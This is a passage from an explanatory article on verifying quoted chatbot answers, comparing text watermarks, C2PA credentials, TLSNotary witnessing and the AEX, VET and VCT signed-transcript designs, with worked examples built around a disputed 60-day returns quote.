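The software draws "machine", "item", "machine" and "product". In the first round, "item" beats one "machine" and "product" beats the other. In the second round, "product" beats "item", so the chatbot writes "product". With these scores, "product" would win about 44% of such tournaments, although the model gave it a probability of only 20%. If the four preceding words were different, the scores would change and might favour "machine". Averaged over all possible scores, the two tokens in a pair are equally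 likely to win, so the watermark favours no word overall.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out each token's tournament scores and averages them. "Product" scored 1 in both rounds, but that alone is weak evidence, because someone who has never seen the key will pick a word with two 1s a quarter of the time. Over a long text, the scores average close to 0.5 for human writing and higher for watermarked writing. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which gives the detector 30 scores for every token.

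### From the Gemini test to current use

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested it on Gemini's users. It sent a random share of their queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million answers. Dathathri and colleagues reported that the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, neither of which was statistically significant. The test showed that the watermark did not make answers noticeably worse, but it did not measure how often a detector recognised watermarked answers.

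Google then introduced SynthID-Text in Gemini and by August 2026 was marking most of its AI-generated text, according to ACS. Anthropic uses a version of the same method. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company marks text from its current models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and many older ones, wherever people use them. With some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer has changed the sampling settings.

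According to OpenAI's help page, the company applies its own watermark, textGrain, to ChatGPT's text only in the European Union. Developers who use OpenAI's models through the API can choose to turn it on. A genuine ChatGPT answer to a user in Michigan may therefore have no watermark.

Few people can run the check. Each detector works only with its own company's key. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for selected businesses and for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and the media. OpenAI said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that access to its detector would start with researchers. A newspaper could apply to test a quotation from Claude, but a customer arguing with a shop would probably have to find someone with access to run the test.

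### Why short quotations are hard to check

The customer's quotation, "Yes, you can return it; the limit is 60 days", has about 13 tokens, counting the punctuation. If the quotation comes from the middle of an answer, a detector can score only about nine of them, because scoring the first four requires earlier tokens that the quotation leaves out.

The effect of length can be calculated. In unmarked text each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Suppose the scores of watermarked text average 0.53, and the company sets the detector's threshold so that only 1% of unmarked texts exceed it:

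| | 9 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scores | 270 | 6,000 |
| Threshold for the average | 0.571 | 0.515 |
| Watermarked texts detected | about 9% | about 99% |

The 0.53 figure is only an illustration, and OpenAI's results for its own watermark are less favourable. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Such passages are roughly 150 words long, far more than most people quote in a post or headline.

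The watermark also needs some freedom of wording. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work. Only "Mathematica" is correct after "Principia", so the watermark can't affect the choice. Similarly, if the shop's chatbot gives "30" a probability of 99%, about 98% of the first-round matches will pair "30" with itself, and the scores will hardly matter. The number the customer and the shop dispute may therefore carry less of the watermark than any other part of the answer.

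Rewriting weakens the watermark further. Rijo reported that in OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Someone who honestly paraphrases or translates an answer before quoting it may therefore end up with text in which no detector can find the watermark.

A detector can also attribute text to a model that did not write it. A fact-checker might test 1,000 long quotations that people in the EU attribute to ChatGPT, where half are genuine and forgers wrote the rest themselves. At the rates OpenAI reports, the detector would flag about 400 genuine quotations and five forgeries, so a positive result would almost always be right. But it would miss 100 genuine quotations, so about one in six unflagged quotations would be genuine. If only ten of the 1,000 were genuine, the detector would flag about eight of those and ten forgeries, so more than half of the positive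 results would be wrong.

*TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing watermark, warns that in legal use a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation that someone used AI. In a dispute over a quotation, a false positive could wrongly accuse the company by attributing to its chatbot words that a customer made up. To evaluate SynthID-Text, *TextSeal* uses a formula that measures how many standard deviations a text's total score lies above the total expected of unmarked text, much like the calculation in the table above. It avoids a detector trained on sample texts, partly because what such a detector learns depends on the samples.

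A detector can also make fewer errors by declining to judge doubtful texts. Dathathri and colleagues tested a detector that did this. Among the texts it judged, it detected 95% of the watermarked ones, with a 1% false positive rate. A court would probably find that more useful than a guess about every exhibit, but the detector would decline to judge most short quotations. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders may be able to imitate a watermark on text the model never wrote, and say that research on such attacks is continuing.

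### What a detected watermark leaves open

Even a correct positive result does not prove that a quoted conversation is authentic. According to Anthropic, its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and the watermark does not identify a user, an organisation or a chat. If the shop's chatbot runs on Claude, the customer could use a private account to have Claude write a false returns policy. That text would carry the same watermark as a real answer from the shop's chatbot.

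The detector would also miss a changed digit. If the customer alters "30" to "60" in a 200-token answer, only the scores of that token and the four after it change. The average in the earlier example would therefore fall only from 0.53 to about 0.529, still above the threshold of 0.515. The answer's hash, by contrast, would no longer match. A watermark has to tolerate small edits because people often correct AI text before they use it, but that tolerance is a serious weakness when the dispute is about one number.

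The watermark does not record the prompt, which is its greatest limitation for authenticating quotations. If the customer crops out the role-play request, a long enough answer will still pass the test because the chatbot chose the words. If Grok's posts had carried a watermark in January 2026, a detector would have treated the "heartfelt apology" and the "defiant non-apology" alike.

A statement that the user dictated can also pass, depending on how much of the wording Claude chose. If Claude repeats a paragraph word for word, it has almost no choice of wording, and the copy will carry little or no mark. The mark is much stronger when the user supplies only the content and Claude chooses the words. Anthropic states, for example, that Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a customer wrote a false returns policy in French and had Claude translate it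 into English, a detector could correctly identify the English text as Claude's, even though every claim in it came from the customer.

A watermark, like a signature, cannot show how typical an answer is. Dathathri and colleagues found that in the configuration Google adopted for Gemini, SynthID-Text made answers to the same prompt vary somewhat less. Asking Gemini the same question many times is still a fair test of the chatbot people use, because they get the watermarked version too.

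*Provenance, Not Proof*, an article from the United Nations University, argues that Claude's marking is narrower than the press coverage suggests. This is true for quotations. A positive test for the mark is still useful when a company denies that its model was involved in a long passage, but the company can then ask what the user typed.

### Content Credentials: a signed record attached to text

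The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from and who changed it. Camera makers and photo-editing companies already use them for images.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how software builds such a record. The software collects statements about the content, called assertions, such as which program created it. It then puts them into a claim and signs the claim with the signer's key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest. The manifest also contains a hash of the content, which would reveal a change from "30" to "60" in an answer of any length.

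Attaching a manifest is easy for an image file, which has room for extra data, but plain text consists only of characters. Version 2.4 of the standard, the successor to the version that C2PA (2026) issued in January, provides three methods. They appear in Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from a company that wrote the text specification and sells services based on it:

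- On a web page, the manifest goes into the page's code, or the code links to it.
- In source code and other structured files, a comment or a block at the start holds the manifest or its address.
- In plain text, the software adds the manifest to the end as a string of invisible characters.

The plain-text method encodes data in variation selectors, which are invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A variation selector normally follows a visible character and selects which form of it to draw. There are 256 selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so each can stand for one byte. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters after the chatbot's ten-word sentence.

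Even C2PA treats this method as a last resort. The documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the method, recommends it only where no other method is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, but they concede that the placement is unlikely to interfere with searching or with how the text appears.

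If a reader copies the whole text, the invisible characters come with it and the credential still works, unless software along the way removes them. A sentence copied from the middle has no credential. If someone copies only the last sentence and the invisible characters after it, the signed record is included, but the hash no longer matches because the rest of the text is missing. This makes the credential much better than a watermark at exposing a cropped answer, but an honest quotation of one sentence will fail the same check unless the reader can get the full text.

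A missing credential is not a sign of forgery. A screenshot removes the credential because it shows the letters but doesn't contain the invisible characters that store it. OpenAI warns that metadata can also disappear when people upload a file or convert it to another format. A watermark can survive a screenshot, because a reader can retype the visible words and test them.

Most chatbot answers never had a credential. Anthropic attaches credentials to files that Claude creates, such as pictures, and relies on the watermark for text. OpenAI lists Content Credentials for images and only textGrain for text. Image credentials could still expose some forged quotations, because a fake screenshot of a conversation drawn by ChatGPT will carry both a credential and a watermark when OpenAI delivers it. They won't expose a forgery made by altering the page in a browser and taking a real screenshot,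 which will carry neither mark.

Unlike a watermark, a C2PA manifest can include the prompt, and the standard has a data type for it. But the signer can leave the prompt out, whereas the signatures in the *VCT* design cover the user's messages as well as the answers.

### What the law requires for text

The main reason AI companies started to watermark text this year is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty does not apply where a system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially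 change what the user supplied.

The Act does not prescribe a particular technique, but a voluntary code gives practical steps. The European Commission announced the code in June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign it agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Anthropic reported that about 190 organisations had signed by August.

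How far the duty should extend to text was controversial. In January, Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft to argue that regulators should not enforce it for plain text. The duty still covered text, but ACS reported an exception for "very short text". The threshold is 200 tokens, according to Kalina Bontcheva, a professor who co-chaired the drafting of the code, as reported by Uuk (2026) in *The Watermarking Era*. A ten-word answer from the shop's chatbot to the customer would probably fall under the exception.

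Article 50 has a separate rule for organisations that use AI to write text on matters of public interest and then publish it. They must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it or it has gone through editorial control, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that quotes a chatbot in an edited article will normally meet that exception. The disclosure would also add little, because it is already clear from an article that quotes Grok by name that the words came from an AI system.

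Neither rule requires a mark to record context such as the prompt, the system prompt, the model version or the number of attempts. This is reasonable for a law meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, and a mark containing users' prompts would seriously threaten their privacy.

California's AI Transparency Act requires disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text. The state passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026. It applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, who must also offer a free detection tool. Where technically feasible, the hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The version and time would help someone check a quoted chatbot answer if the Act required them for text. The Act does not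 require the prompt for any kind of content.

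## Having a third party witness the session: TLSNotary

Chatbot answers carry watermarks and content labels only if the provider adds them. TLSNotary, a free protocol, works without the provider's help. A third party takes part in the user's connection to a website without seeing the text, and can later confirm what the website sent. The project began among Bitcoin users in 2013, according to TLSNotary (2025). PSE, a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation, rebuilt it in 2022.

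### Why a secure connection is no proof to others

Connections to web addresses that begin with "https" use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the traffic between a browser and a server. When a connection starts, the server presents a certificate showing that the server belongs to, say, the shop in the coffee-machine dispute. The browser and the server then agree on secret keys that both hold.

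With each message, the server sends a short code computed from the text and a key it shares with the customer's computer. If someone on the network changes "30 days" to "60 days", the code no longer matches the text and the browser rejects the message. But because the customer's computer has the key, the customer can change the number, compute a matching code and save a record that looks exactly like one from the shop. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* therefore compares a record that a user makes alone to a screenshot.

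A digital signature from the server would solve this, but TLS does not sign the data it carries. Researchers have proposed a version that does, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), but every website would have to upgrade to it.

A witness has to take part while the connection is open. One who arrives later sees only files from a user who held the whole key throughout and could have used it to forge a record that passes every test a true one would. To prevent forgery, someone else must hold part of the key while the answer is arriving, so that the user does not have all of it.

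### How a reporter could check a source's chat

Suppose the customer tells a reporter about the chatbot's "60 days" answer, and the shop keeps past chats in customers' accounts. The original connection closed weeks ago, but the customer can open the saved chat over a new one, with the reporter's computer as the verifier. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, describe the procedure in detail. In outline:

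1. The customer's computer contacts the shop's server. The customer's and reporter's computers together agree on a key with the server, and each ends up with only a share of it.
2. The two computers jointly encrypt the customer's request for the saved chat.
3. The server sends the chat, and they jointly decrypt it. Only the customer sees the text.
4. The customer's computer sends the reporter's a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the text without showing it.
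5. After the connection closes, the reporter's computer reveals its share of the key, so that the customer can check that it followed the rules. The customer now has the whole key, but too late to change the text.
6. The customer chooses which parts of the chat to reveal. The reporter's software checks that they match the commitment and that the certificate belongs to the shop.

The key splitting in step 1 is easier to follow with unrealistically small numbers. Everyone picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder:

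| | Secret number | Remainder sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 3 | 10 | 6 (share of the key) |
| Reporter | 5 | 20 | 16 (share of the key) |
| Shop | 6 | 8 | 4 (the whole key) |

The customer multiplies 10 by the reporter's 20, divides by 23 and sends the shop the remainder, 16. The shop raises 16 to the power of its own secret number and gets a remainder of 4, which is the key. The customer and the reporter each raise the shop's 8 to the power of their own secret numbers. The customer gets a remainder of 6 and the reporter gets 16. The product of these two shares also leaves a remainder of 4, but neither person tells the other their share. TLSNotary uses elliptic-curve arithmetic instead, with numbers far too large to guess.

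The two computers encrypt and decrypt without combining their shares by using secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a result from inputs that each side keeps secret. One computer writes the calculation as a long series of simple logical steps and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random code. The other works through the steps without learning what the codes for the first computer's inputs stand for.

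This takes a lot of data. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that a user would have to upload about 39 megabytes to send a 1-kilobyte request and receive 100 kilobytes. Speed depends mainly on the internet connection. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports that a version installed on the computer took 14.9 seconds over cable and 4.0 seconds over fibre.

If the shop does not save chats, the customer has nothing to reload. The customer could ask the question again with the reporter's computer taking part, but that would prove only that the chatbot gave the new answer.

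### Being the verifier or trusting a notary

The reporter took part in the connection and knows that they did not help the customer cheat, so they need to trust only the shop's server and their own software. The newspaper's readers also have to trust the reporter, as they would with an ordinary interview, because the reporter and the customer held the whole key between them and could have invented the conversation together.

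Often the person who needs convincing cannot be online during the chat, such as a judge who may want to check it a year later. The customer can instead use a notary, an independent party that runs the verifier's software and signs a statement, called an attestation, that the exchange took place. Anyone can check the signature later, but the notary could have helped the customer invent the exchange, so Kalka and Kirejczyk warn that whoever relies on the attestation "must absolutely trust the Notary".

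The customer does not have to trust the notary with the conversation. According to TLSNotary, a notary sees when the session took place and the number and length of the requests and responses, but not their text or the name of the website.

TLSNotary's *Introduction* suggests asking for attestations from several notaries, so that a dishonest customer would have to corrupt more than one. This works well for a saved chat, because the customer can load the same text once with each notary, but badly for a live chat, because each notary would witness a separate session and the chatbot might word its answer differently every time.

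Another safeguard is to run the notary's software in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that its operator should not be able to read or alter. In *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK*, a talk from the company Primus Labs, Xie (2025) recommends this to guard against collusion. The enclave makes it hard for the notary's operator to sign a false attestation, but everyone has to trust the company that makes or runs the enclave.

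Some services let the enclave fetch the web page itself, which is faster but worse for privacy. Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, switched to this method and cut its payment checks from about 30 seconds to less than one, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026). But the enclave receives the user's login token and the whole page. TLSNotary's developers, who admit they are not neutral, object that an attacker who broke the enclave's security could steal the login. A source whose chat is confidential has good reason to worry about this.

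TLSNotary also has a faster proxy mode, described in *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026). The verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the website and keeps a copy. The user then proves that the text matches this traffic with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. An attacker could defeat this by redirecting the verifier's connection to a fake server, and some websites may block the verifier's address. The developers recommend the slower mode for legal attestations.

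### What the customer can still hide

The reporter's check would be strong evidence that the "60 days" sentence is authentic. The customer could not have made it up, edited it in the browser or taken it from a lookalike website.

A TLSNotary proof would be much weaker evidence that the record is complete. TLSNotary allows selective disclosure, so a user can reveal part of an authenticated record and hide the rest. The customer needs this because the page may contain a home address, and the request contains a login token that would let anyone into the account. But the customer could also hide the role-play request and reveal only the answer. The answer would still pass every check, because TLSNotary prevents a user from changing the text but not from hiding parts of it.

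The reporter can see that something is hidden but not whether it is an address or a prompt. Websites usually send such data with labels, so the reporter can ask the customer to reveal every label and hide only the contents of the private fields. If a message is too personal to show, the reporter should state in the story that the customer withheld it and where it came in the chat.

Even if the customer reveals the whole session, it doesn't include the system prompt. The shop's server adds the prompt after the question arrives and sends both to the model over a separate connection that doesn't pass through the customer's computer. ChatGPT's system prompt likewise stays on OpenAI's servers. A ChatGPT user could show their custom instructions and memories by opening them in a witnessed session. Reclaim Protocol, which sells a similar service, advertises a ready-made proof of a ChatGPT user's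 email address and memories, though not of conversations. Such a proof shows the memories on the day of the check, which may differ from those ChatGPT had when it answered.

Conversations through an API can mislead in another way. The user's software often resends the whole conversation with each new question, including the chatbot's earlier answers, and the user can rewrite those answers before sending them. A notarised session would prove that the user sent the earlier answers, but not that the model wrote them, because only the newest answer comes from the provider's server.

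TLSNotary also does not show how typical an answer is. A customer who asked the question in fifty new chats can have a notary witness them reloading only the one that said "60 days" and never mention the others. To check this, the reporter could ask the chatbot the same question fifty times, which does not require TLSNotary unless the answer depends on the customer's account. The proof also does not show that the answer is reliable. The shop's server did send the sentence, even though it misstates the shop's policy.

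Anyone who receives a notarised chat as evidence should therefore ask for:

- the name of the verifier or notary, and any connection with the person quoting the chat
- the website's name and the time of the session
- every turn of the conversation, with a label on anything hidden
- the custom instructions and memories, if the chatbot uses them
- the number of other attempts, which the user has to report honestly.

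### VET: proofs for AI agents

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, December 2025) applies these methods to AI agents, programs in which a language model makes decisions and acts on them. The researchers, all at the University of Oxford, wanted to protect the public from an agent's host, the person or company that runs it. A host can replace the model, change its answers or write them by hand. The paper cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

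In the VET design, the host publishes an identity document for the agent. It names the model, the web address where the model runs, the tools the agent may use and the notary's public key. It also contains hashes of the code that builds each request and reads each answer. A hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity, so a host who changes the model has to give the agent a new identity. Anyone who receives an output can then check it in three steps:

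1. They check the notary's signature and confirm that the exchange took place with the named server.
2. They check that the request and response fit the code listed in the document.
3. They check that the output matches the text in the server's response.

This would catch a host who wrote the answer themselves, as long as the notary is honest. The design assumes the model's provider behaves correctly, so it would not catch a provider that secretly used a weaker model.

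Grigor and colleagues report that notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. Their measurements support this for the first message in a conversation, but not for long conversations:

| Model | Direct call | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
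| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |

By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long, because each request contains the whole conversation so far and the two sides have more text to encrypt together. Even so, nine seconds is a short wait for someone who needs evidence. Running the notary in a secure enclave added only about 12% to the total time for 32 messages.

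The researchers also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to buy and sell. It publishes a proof with each decision, and a notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average. VeriTrade lets an enclave fetch market prices, since these are public.

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can still choose which outputs to reveal. A host who wanted to sell could keep asking Claude until it recommended selling, then publish only that answer with a valid proof. The host could also delay an answer or present an old proof as new. The researchers suggest using timestamps or unpredictable public random numbers to detect old proofs, but leave selective disclosure to future work. VET also lets hosts hide proprietary prompts, which protects trade secrets but keeps readers from seeing everything that produced an answer.

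### How ready the tools are

The developers released Beta 1 of TLSNotary on 14 November 2026. Their announcement describes the software as already in use in "real-world deployments" but not yet generally available. PSE's *TLSNotary*, a roadmap, planned a production-ready version for the second half of 2026 and listed work on TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, as paused. TLSNotary supports only the older TLS 1.2, so it cannot witness a session with a website that requires TLS 1.3. The project has withdrawn earlier versions, including one called PageSigner, because of a security vulnerability, so anyone checking a proof should also ask which version produced it.

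Related tools are more developed, mostly in finance, and *πCreds* (2026) reports that several are in production. Xie counted 360,000 successful attestations with Primus Labs' tools by 2025, and said that the company's browser extension could prove within two minutes that a 200-kilobyte image came from ChatGPT.

The closest published use of TLSNotary with chatbot conversations is a research prototype, *ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers passed on other people's questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that the people asking could stay anonymous. A volunteer could have altered the answers, so the system regularly audited volunteers with TLSNotary. An audit could take up to two minutes, while users received answers in 15 seconds on average, so *ProxyGPT* did not notarise every answer and added a reputation system for volunteers.

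No newsroom or court appears to have used TLSNotary or a similar tool to authenticate a chatbot conversation. In a US federal court, a party could try to authenticate the record under Rule 901(b)(9) by having an expert explain the process, but the judge would have no earlier case to follow. Reporters already verify leaked data case by case, as an article in The Intercept (2023) describes. A reporter who can meet the customer can have them open the saved chat on the reporter's own computer, as a French court officer would. TLSNotary is more useful when the two cannot meet, or when the customer does not want the reporter to see the rest of the account.

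## Transcripts signed by the provider: AEX and VCT

TLSNotary needs an outside witness because websites do not sign the text they send. If a chatbot's provider signed its transcripts, a customer could forward the file, and anyone with the provider's public key could check it years later. Two designs from 2026 describe how this might work. AEX signs the link between one request and one answer, while VCT covers every conversation in a user's account.

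### How AEX signs a request and its answer

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an addition to the APIs of language models. Guan is mainly concerned about resellers, and cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services, appearing in 187 research papers, that claimed to be compatible with the official APIs. Of the endpoints the auditors tested, 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity.

With AEX, the response arrives in its usual form with one extra field. The field contains a hash of the request, a hash of the answer and the signature of an "issuer", which can be the provider or a gateway that passes on its traffic. Software can write the same data in several ways, for instance with the fields in a different order, and this would change the hash. AEX therefore rewrites the data in a standard form first, shown here as S(…). Commas mean that the software joins the items in that order:

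1. Request hash: r = SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1", S(choice of fields, selected fields, nonce))
2. Answer hash: o = SHA-256("AEX-RESP-V1", S(response))
3. The issuer signs a record that contains both r and o.

The labels in quotation marks prevent anyone from passing off the hash of a request as the hash of a response. The nonce is an optional random number from the user's software. Without it, an outsider who saw r could hash likely questions until one matched. A reporter could also choose the nonce and give it to a source, which would show that the source sent the request afterward.

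To check a quoted answer, the reporter needs the original request, the response and the attestation. The reporter's software recomputes both hashes and checks the signature with the issuer's public key. The reporter must also decide whether to trust the issuer, since a forger can publish a key too.

### Which parts of the request AEX covers

The user's software chooses how much of the request goes into r:

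- "full" covers the entire request.
- "top_level_exclude" covers everything except certain named fields, such as a tracking number that a gateway adds along the way.
- "top_level_include" covers only the named fields. It also records which of them were absent, so that a gateway cannot add one unnoticed.

A careless or dishonest choice of fields can make an attestation nearly worthless. If a customer includes only the field with the model's name, the signature will be valid but will not cover the question, so the customer could attach the answer to a different question. But the choice is part of r, so the customer cannot present a narrow attestation as a full one.

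A full attestation can cover more than one exchange if the software resends the whole conversation with each question. An attestation for the "60 days" answer would then also cover an earlier role-play request, and r would no longer match if the customer removed that request. The attestation does not cover earlier turns if the provider stores the conversation and the request contains only the newest question. It never covers later turns, such as a correction.

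In the coffee-machine dispute, a provider's attestation would go to the shop, because the shop's software sends the request. The customer could check it only if the shop revealed the full request, including its system prompt. The shop could instead sign its own exchange with the customer. AEX lets it add a signed receipt linking r to e, the hash of the request after the shop changed it. The customer would learn that the shop had changed the request, but not how.

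### Signing an answer that arrives in pieces

Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. To sign one, AEX links the pieces in a chain:

1. It starts with c₀ = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1", r, e). If nobody has declared a change to the request, e equals r.
2. For piece number i, it computes hᵢ = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1", i, S(piece i)).
3. It adds the piece to the chain with cᵢ = SHA-256(cᵢ₋₁, hᵢ).
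4. After the last piece, n, the value cₙ serves as the answer hash.

Suppose the "60 days" answer arrives in three pieces. If someone changes, drops or swaps any of them, c₃ changes. The issuer must put its final signature on the last piece, so a reader can also tell if the end is missing. It can also sign checkpoints along the way. If it signs one after the second piece and the connection then fails, the customer could still prove what the first two pieces contained.

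AEX allows checkpoints only for the original stream. If a gateway removes personal data from an answer or combines the streamed pieces into one response, AEX can still use signed receipts to link the complete original answer to the complete new one.

### What an AEX signature does not prove

Guan acknowledges that an attestation does not prove that the answer is true, that a particular set of model weights produced it, or that it was free of influence from a hidden prompt or private search results. Guan also notes that a dishonest issuer can sign anything, and that if a gateway declares that it edited the answer, the receipt does not show that the edit was reasonable.

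AEX also does not count attempts, so a customer with fifty valid attestations can publish only one.

The design adds little delay. In 100 test runs with a simulated model, every response passed the checks, and checking typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. Guan ran the tests on a single computer, so they show that the protocol works but not how it would perform at a large provider.

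### Hash chains and Merkle trees

VCT, the design by Xing and colleagues, uses two ways of combining hashes. One is a hash chain, in which each record is hashed together with the hash of the record before it. For three records, h₁ = Hash(0, record 1), h₂ = Hash(h₁, record 2) and h₃ = Hash(h₂, record 3). A change to record 1 changes h₁, and therefore h₂ and h₃. Anyone who has h₃ from a trusted source can detect a change to any of the records, but needs all three records to do so.

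A Merkle tree lets a checker verify one item without seeing the others. Suppose four items have hashes A, B, C and D. The software combines the hashes in pairs, AB = Hash(A, B) and CD = Hash(C, D), and then computes the root, Hash(AB, CD). To show that the third item belongs under that root, its owner supplies the item along with the hashes D and AB. The checker computes C, then CD, then the root. For about 1,000 items, the proof needs only ten hashes.

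### How VCT covers a whole account

VCT builds one hash for an account in four steps:

1. It treats a question and its answer as a pair. The pair's hash covers the previous pair's hash, the question, the answer, the model settings, any uploaded files and the time.
2. Successive pairs form a hash chain, called a branch.
3. The last hash of every branch in a conversation goes into a Merkle tree. Its root represents the conversation.
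4. The roots of all the conversations go into another Merkle tree. Its root represents the account, and both the user's device and the provider's server sign it.

Each new pair changes the account root, so both sides sign again. Before signing, the user's device checks that the new root follows from the last one it accepted.

Two signatures are useful when the provider is a party to the dispute, as in *Raine*. Neither OpenAI nor the family could alter an old conversation alone, because doing so would require both OpenAI's key and the user's. The user's devices also compare the roots they have received. If the provider has shown a phone and a laptop incompatible histories, the two signed roots prove it.

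The structure keeps a record of changes that ordinary chat websites may hide:

- When a user regenerates an answer, VCT starts a new branch from the pair before it. The old answer remains in its own branch.
- When a user edits an earlier prompt, VCT also starts a new branch at that point and keeps the original.
- When a user deletes a chat, VCT replaces its root with Hash("DEL_SESSION", old root, time of deletion). The provider can erase the text, but the account still shows that a conversation existed and when the user deleted it.

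In the Krafton case, such a record would have shown the court when Changhan Kim deleted his chat. It would not have restored the wording, but the court could have used the old root to check any surviving copy.

VCT's records have no dedicated field for the system prompt, custom instructions or memory. The model settings field may hold additional parameters, but a provider could leave these out and still sign a valid record.

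### What the VCT prototype costs

Xing and colleagues tested a prototype on one computer. The times below exclude the network, permanent storage and the model's own work:

| Test account | Add a pair, start or delete a chat, or create a branch | Combine changes from several devices | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one chat, very short text | About 0.3 ms | About 0.3 ms | Not reported |
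| 20 chats, about 41 bytes per pair | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms | 299% |
| 20 chats, about 21 KB per pair | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms | 0.9% |
| 100 chats, very short text | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms | About 300% |

None of these delays would be noticeable beside the seconds a model may take to answer. The 0.9% storage figure depends on long text. The hashes and signatures for 20 chats took up 20,896 bytes regardless of text length, so their share fell as the text grew. A 21 KB pair contains several thousand words and a file description. For pairs of about 1,000 bytes, closer to a customer-service exchange, the hashes and signatures would add between a tenth and a fifth to storage. That is still only about 21 KB for the whole account, although the total grows with use.

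### Sharing two turns of a four-turn chat

Suppose the shop's chatbot uses VCT, and the customer has a conversation with four turns. The customer regenerates the answer in the second turn, so the record contains five pairs:

| Pair | Contents | Previous pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | The customer asks the chatbot to play a rival shop with a 60-day limit | None |
| B | The customer asks about returning a coffee machine; the chatbot gives the real limit, 30 days | A |
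| C | The same question with a regenerated answer: "Yes, you can return it; the limit is 60 days" | A |
| D | The customer asks whether the box is necessary, and the chatbot says it is | C |
| E | The customer asks for the shop's real limit, and the chatbot says 30 days | D |

The customer wants to send a reporter only C and D. VCT handles this as follows:

1. It has already computed a = Hash(0, A), b = Hash(a, B), c = Hash(a, C), d = Hash(c, D) and e = Hash(d, E).
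2. The branches end in b and e, so the root of this conversation is Hash(b, e). If the customer has one other conversation, with root m, the account root is Hash(Hash(b, e), m). The customer and the shop have both signed it.
3. The customer selects C and D. The shop's server sends the customer's device a proof that both pairs belong under the signed account root.
4. The server puts C and D into a new chain with no link to A, B or E. Both sides sign the last hash of the new chain and the time.
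5. The reporter receives C, D, the last hash, the time and the two signatures. The reporter's software rebuilds the new chain and checks the signatures.

If the customer changes "60" to "90" or drops D after signing, the check fails. But the reporter cannot tell that A, B and E existed. The proof that links C and D to the account went to the customer's device, not to the reporter. The new chain begins with C, as though the conversation had started there.

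Xing and colleagues claim that a recipient can detect omissions, but their proof covers only pairs missing from the set that both sides signed. This protects the customer if a server drops D from the shared page, but it doesn't protect the reporter if the customer never selected A. The gap is serious because the paper lists selective disclosure by a dishonest user among the threats it addresses.

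The protocol may even make a misleading excerpt more convincing, because it places the selected pairs next to each other under two valid signatures even if they weren't adjacent in the original. The published steps don't require the pairs to come from the same conversation. Each pair has a timestamp, so a long gap might make the reporter suspicious, but gaps also appear when someone leaves the computer. In this example no gap would be visible, since C and D were consecutive.

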